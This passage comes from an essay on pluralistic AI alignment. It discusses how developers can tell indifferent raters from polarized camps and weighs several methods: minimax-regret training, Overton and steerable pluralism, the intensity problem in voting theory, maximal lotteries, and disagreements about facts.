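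Strength of preference also has little meaning in some theories until there is a third option. *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy* (2026) notes that with only two options, expected-utility preferences coincide with a simple ranking. Expected-utility theory infers utilities from choices between gambles, and their zero point and unit are arbitrary, so everyone who prefers A to B can have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for B. With a third option, C, someone who prefers A to B might be indifferent between C and a gamble with a 40 percent chance of A and a 60 percent chance of B. Someone who liked C better would need a higher chance of A to be indifferent.

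Asking raters to compare A with C can help tell polarized groups from indifferent ones. If raters always pick the option they value more, the two camps split evenly between A and C, while everyone in the indifferent group picks A. But if all three pairs split evenly, the answers don't show which option is the compromise. It is C if the camps rank the options A, C, B and B, C, A, but B if they rank them A, B, C and C, B, A.

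Tossing a coin between A and B also treats the camps fairly. It gives every member of both camps an expected value of 5, more than the 4 they get from C, but half of them end up with 0. If an AI system answers many small questions of this kind, such as how long a summary should be, alternating between A and B gives everyone about 5 on average. For a single decision with serious consequences, such as advice about an operation, a good average over many cases does little for the people who lose.

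### Minimizing the largest regret

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a different standard for serving several groups with one language model. They first use EM-DPO to train a model for each type of rater, then look for a single model that minimizes the largest regret of any type. A type's regret is its expected reward from its own best model minus its expected reward from the shared model.

| Shared answer | Regret of the camp that prefers A | Regret of the camp that prefers B |
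|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0 | 10 |
| Always C | 6 | 6 |
| A or B, by coin toss | 5 | 5 |

By this standard C is better than always giving A, but the coin toss is better still. If everyone values A and B at 5, always giving A causes no regret at all. (The full method also penalizes the shared model for moving far from its starting point.)

In the simplest version of the algorithm, all types begin with equal weight. The algorithm trains the shared model on the weighted data, measures each type's regret, and gives more weight to the types with the largest regret. It then repeats these steps.

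An older approach maximizes the reward of the worst-off group instead. The two approaches can select different answers when no answer is worth much to one group. Suppose answer D is worth 10 to one group and 2 to another, answer E is worth 3 to both, and no answer is worth more than 3 to the second group. Maximizing the lowest reward selects E, which gives the second group 1 point more than D but the first group 7 points less. Minimizing the largest regret selects D, because the largest regret is 1 under D and 7 under E.

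Regret also suits comparison data better, because Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero point. Adding 10 to all of one group's scores can change which group appears worst off but does not change anyone's regret. Comparing regret between groups still requires the size of a unit to be comparable between them.

Because the method minimizes the largest regret, a type that makes up 5 percent of raters gets as much protection as one that makes up 95 percent. This helps real minorities, but if a clustering algorithm splits indifferent raters into two groups by chance, the shared model may lose quality by reconciling preferences that nobody holds.

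### Three forms of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways an AI system can be pluralistic. An Overton-pluralistic system presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of views the public finds acceptable.) A steerable system answers from a particular perspective or set of values when a user asks it to. A distributionally pluralistic system gives each answer as often as some reference population does.

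**Presenting several answers.** Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. In an even split, half of the raters support each answer, so both qualify whether the raters are opposed or guessing. When there are two camps, presenting both answers lets all users find their own view and see the other one. When two answers differ only by a comma, presenting both is pointless. Sorensen and colleagues suggest grouping answers by meaning, which would merge these two but not two different recipes that people like equally well. A user who wanted one recipe then has more to read. This error is usually small, so this form of pluralism is fairly safe when a developer doesn't know the cause of a split.

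A balanced overview also has a drawback for the camps, because people who want a direct answer may see it as a compromise like C. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give such overviews, without separate models for different communities. A developer who uses this kind of training still has to decide which questions call for an overview.

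The camps gain most from steering, where a system adapts to each user, since everyone in them gets 10 instead of an average of 5. Indifferent users gain nothing. But the system has to know what each user wants, and demographic groups are a poor substitute for that knowledge. When Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from different social groups, chance-corrected agreement on toxicity within the groups was only 0.33 to 0.44. Steering a model toward "conservative" or "female" raters therefore means choosing one answer for people who disagree considerably with each other. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad categories can lead to stereotypes.

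It can also be hard to check that steering has worked. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compares language models applying an organization's decision policy. In one domain, the models' final decisions were about equally accurate, even though some models followed the intended reasoning much more closely than others. So a model steered toward one camp's views may give the right answers for that camp on the test questions, but through reasoning that fails on other questions.

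**Matching a population.** A model that answers A half the time and B half the time matches an evenly split population, whether the raters are indifferent or polarized. Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing whole distributions of answers instead of averages. This helps when a survey has five possible answers, but with two options the distribution shows only the 50–50 split. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* names OpinionsQA and GlobalOpinionsQA, both based on survey answers, as widely used tests of this form of pluralism.

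The match is of little use to a user who belongs to a camp. A model that draws its answer at random, without regard to who is asking, gives that user the unwanted answer half of the time. The average value is 5, the same as if the model always answered A. An indifferent user loses nothing from the random draw because both answers are equally good to them.

Matching a population makes more sense for simulating surveys, which is one of the uses Sorensen and colleagues have in mind. The difference still matters there once researchers simulate more than one answer per person. Suppose they create 100 artificial respondents and ask each one the same question twice. If the model draws a new answer each time, about half will switch. That is realistic for people who are guessing, but badly wrong for people split into two firm camps. To imitate the camps, the researchers would have to give each respondent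 a lasting view.

### Averaging, personalizing or asking further

Saravanan and colleagues turn their measures of disagreement into a rule for choosing what to do about it. The rule uses α, the share of responses without a strict preference, and τ, the persistent disagreement:

- If α is above 0.15, ask for more information or abstain.
- If α is 0.15 or less and τ is above 0.15, personalize.
- If neither is above 0.15, treat the disagreement as noise and average it away.

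They tested the rule on three kinds of simulated questions, using the same set of average directions for each kind so that no one could tell the kinds apart from anonymous picks.

| Correct action | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalize | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask further | 0.02 | 0.35 |

The rule chose reliably among averaging, personalizing and asking further only when it had both repeated answers and a "no preference" option. Without the option, it confused averaging with asking further. Without repeated answers, it confused averaging with personalizing.

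The test shows that a developer needs richer data to follow this rule, but not that the rule is good. The researchers defined the correct action by the two thresholds, and no simulated person was better or worse off as a result. If 60 percent of raters form two firm camps and 40 percent never have a preference, the rule calls for asking further, although most people would benefit from personalized answers. It also calls for asking further when every rater finds the two answers equally good. A follow-up question might help a rater who is torn or uninformed, but an indifferent rater has already given a complete answer.

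*LIVS* (2025), a dataset of judgments about images of public spaces, shows that neutral answers can be hard to interpret. Roughly half of its comparisons were neutral, which the paper interprets as a sign of persistent tensions over how the spaces should look. Xu and colleagues instead argue that annotators who all choose "tie" are indifferent and do not disagree. Either interpretation could be right for a given pair of images. A city planner would want to consult residents further if they felt torn, but could simply choose a design if they didn't mind.

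A developer can also weigh the costs directly. Suppose it costs each user the equivalent of 1 point to tell the system what they want. Personalizing then gives the two camps 9 points instead of 5, but it gives indifferent users 4 instead of 5. If the developer thinks there is a probability p that the split reflects two camps, personalizing is better on average when:

9p + 4(1 − p) > 5

This holds when p is above 20 percent. If the loss from personalizing were 4 points, p would have to be above 80 percent. So the threshold should depend on how much people stand to gain, which a fixed limit on τ leaves out. For example, two camps that barely care about the length of an answer can have a τ of 1 and still gain less from personalizing than they lose.

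There is some evidence that averaging away disagreement affects the trained model. Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on several versions of the same toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by roughly 53 percent more than using majority votes. But the full dataset had about three ratings per item while the majority-vote version had one label, so some of the improvement may have come from more training data. Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model serves each group of users better.

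### Should strong preferences count for more?

Personalizing avoids weighing one camp against another, but it isn't always possible. A system needs a common policy on some questions, such as when to refuse a request that could harm other people. If two camps disagree about such a policy, a developer has to decide whether the camp that cares more should prevail.

Political theorists call this the intensity problem. Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The “Intensity” Problem and Democratic Theory*, introduce it with two couples deciding how to spend an evening. Three of the four have mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Some theorists would say he should have his way because that is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel. Kendall and Carey quote the political scientist Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1956 that even a supporter of majority rule might find it intolerable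 when a bare majority slightly prefers one option and a large minority strongly prefers the other.

Utilitarians argue for counting how strongly people prefer an option, as well as how many prefer it. If 51 people prefer A by 1 point and 49 prefer B by 10, choosing A makes the majority better off by a total of 51 points and the minority worse off by 490, yet A wins an equal vote. Someone who believes in political equality can reply that each person is entitled to the same influence, and that counting strength gives more influence to people with stronger feelings. Utilitarians also appeal to equality, since they count a point of benefit the same no matter who receives it, so the disagreement is about whether people's votes or their interests should have equal weight.

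*Five to Four* (Waldron, 2014) lists three usual defences of majority decision: it is efficient, it is a way of finding the objectively best answer, and it respects political equality. Political equality is the strongest objection to giving more weight to people who feel more strongly. Efficiency is a weaker objection in AI training, because a developer can ask raters for a little more information at low cost. Finding the best answer matters when the question has one, and then the strength of people's wishes is irrelevant.

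Dahl thought that no constitutional or procedural rule could solve the intensity problem, according to Wikisum's *Dahl*, a set of student notes on his book. He also considered two equal groups with strong and opposite beliefs to be incompatible with democracy, and gave the American Civil War as an example. In his view, democracies last because most citizens already agree on basic values. AI developers have an advantage over legislators because they can often give each camp its own answer.

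Kendall and Carey worry that a system that ignores strong feelings may lose the cooperation it needs from the losing side. They don't think intense preferences should win just because they are intense. This concern gives a practical reason to pay attention to intensity, but acting on it rewards groups for threatening not to cooperate. Kendall and Carey also doubt that polls asking how strongly people agree measure intensity in a way that is useful for politics.

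If raters know that strong preferences count for more, they have a reason to exaggerate them. Suppose that 50 raters prefer A by 2 points, 50 prefer B by 4, and the scale goes up to 10. Honest reports favour B. If everyone reports 10, the result is a tie, as it would be with ordinary votes. If only A's supporters exaggerate, A wins because B's supporters were honest. Limited budgets and real costs make exaggeration less attractive but don't eliminate it. Paid annotators who will never use the system may have little reason either to exaggerate or to report their feelings carefully.

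If preference strengths are added up, one fanatic who prefers B by 1,000 points would outweigh 99 raters who prefer A by 1. A developer can limit each person's preference to 10 points, in which case A wins by 99 to 10. But the limit also reduces the weight of someone who really does have a hundred times as much at stake, such as a patient whose life depends on the answer. Another solution is to rule out some options before counting, such as answers that would violate someone's rights. Sorensen and colleagues take this approach when they suggest that developers may exclude hate speech from the perspectives a model can adopt.

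Recent work on AI alignment has taken both sides. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues that alignment needs information about how strongly people prefer one answer to another, and its main proof uses a case where people agree on which answers are better. For example, two versions of a language model might differ on only two prompts, with one giving the better answer to a medical question and the other telling the better joke. Two people could agree on which answer is better for each prompt and still prefer different versions, because one cares more about medicine and the other about jokes. Their comparisons of answers would be identical, so no method that uses only these comparisons can always choose the right version. The paper proposes asking people how much they would pay for a better answer.

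A less demanding method is to ask people whether their preference is strong or weak. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that many preference datasets already contain such answers, and models them as the share of people whose preference exceeds some threshold. Of the people in the two camps, who value their favourite at 10 and the alternative at 0, half would report a strong preference for A and half for B. Nobody in the indifferent group would report a strong preference. People may mean different things by "strong", but the contrast here is large, so this should matter less than it would when weighing one camp against the other.

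*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) argues instead for following the majority. In one of its simulations, two fifths of people rank three options X, Y, Z and three fifths rank them Z, X, Y. A majority prefers Z to each of the others, but standard training from human feedback chooses X almost every time, as the Borda count would. The paper's alternative, based on maximal lotteries, chooses Z. A maximal lottery is a mix of options that no other mix would beat in head-to-head votes.

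Whether Z is really the better choice depends on information the rankings don't contain. Both of the following sets of values fit them:

| Values for the three fifths who prefer Z | Values for the two fifths who prefer X | Average for X | Average for Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z 10, X 9, Y 0 | X 10, Y 5, Z 0 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| Z 10, X 1, Y 0 | X 10, Y 9, Z 8 | 4.6 | 9.2 |

In the first row, the majority would hardly notice if it got X, while the minority would hate Z. In the second row, the opposite is true. Both rows have the same maximal lottery. Maximal lotteries also give no guidance when two options split people evenly, because no mix of the two beats any other. Always choosing A, always choosing B and tossing a coin are all maximal lotteries, whether people are indifferent or strongly opposed.

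Who gets counted is a separate question. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) selects or reweights raters to correct for biased participation. (Sortition means choosing representatives by lot.) This might show that an apparent 50–50 split is really 60–40 in the population. But it gives every rater in the corrected sample a vote without measuring how much they care, so it does not solve the intensity problem.

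When a developer has to make a single decision, they can at least record the disagreement. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court that issues one ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions. They also point to work in which an AI mediator helped small groups find common ground by drafting statements based on the members' written views. Neither approach is useful when raters are indifferent, because there is no disagreement to record or mediate.

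### Indifference from ignorance or low expectations

Indifferent raters can safely be ignored only if they know what is at stake. Poorer students who have never heard of the Pell Grant, for example, may see no difference between an answer about college admissions that mentions it and one that doesn't. If they learned that the grant could pay for much of their education, many would strongly prefer the answer that mentions it.

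Kendall and Carey observe that most surveys had found Americans apathetic about major issues, meaning that they did not know or did not care. Not knowing and not caring call for different responses. A developer can tell them apart by explaining what the options mean and asking again. Raters who still have no preference are more likely to be truly indifferent.

Low expectations can have a similar effect. Speakers of a language that AI systems handle badly may compare two clumsy answers and see little reason to prefer one. If they have never seen a good answer in their language, they may also give both a passable rating. Philosophers call preferences that people have adjusted to poor circumstances "adaptive". Treating these raters as satisfied would leave them with bad service because they are used to it.

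Minimizing the largest regret doesn't solve this, because the method measures a group's regret against the best model it can learn from that group's own judgments. If those judgments show no preference, the method learns nearly equal rewards for all answers, so the group's regret appears close to zero whatever the shared model does. The group then gets little weight in training, even if it has the most to gain. A developer would first have to show these raters some better answers.

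Refusing to believe that people are indifferent is also dangerous, because a developer may then substitute their own view of what people ought to want. Offering raters information or better examples avoids most of this problem, because they still make the judgment themselves.

### Camps that disagree about facts

Two camps can be stable and strongly opposed even when one of them is wrong. Suppose half of the raters believe the Moon landings happened and half believe NASA faked them. Both camps would repeat their answers, respond quickly and turn down a bonus for switching. All of this would be evidence of two real camps, and a system that followed the usual advice to personalize its answers would tell each camp what it already believes.

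Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can conclusively verify it, and they argue for presenting several reasonable answers only when a question has no established correct one. Without this limit, presenting both sides creates a false balance. When the evidence is incomplete, they suggest stating how much support each answer has.

*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) goes further and argues against basing an AI system's basic values on aggregated preferences. Widespread agreement does not make a claim true, and majorities have often supported discriminatory norms. The paper proposes a floor of principles that an AI system's answers must satisfy, which rules out false assertions even when a law demands them. One objection is that such principles lack the legitimacy of democratically negotiated norms. The paper replies that the legitimacy of a process is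 separate from the quality of its results. It adds that aggregated preferences are less democratic than they sound, since in practice they come only from the people the annotation budget reached.

That reply is more convincing for questions of fact, where evidence can show that a majority is wrong, than for questions of value, where whoever writes the principles sides with one of the camps.

Many disputes involve both facts and values. Two people may disagree about building a nuclear power station because one thinks accidents are more likely, or because one is less willing to accept the same risk. An AI system can give both of them the same estimate of the risk and still help each argue for their own conclusion. To find out which kind of disagreement it faces, a developer could show raters the evidence and ask the question again. If the camps move closer together, at least part of the split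 was about the facts. If they don't, they may have different values, or one camp may not trust the evidence.
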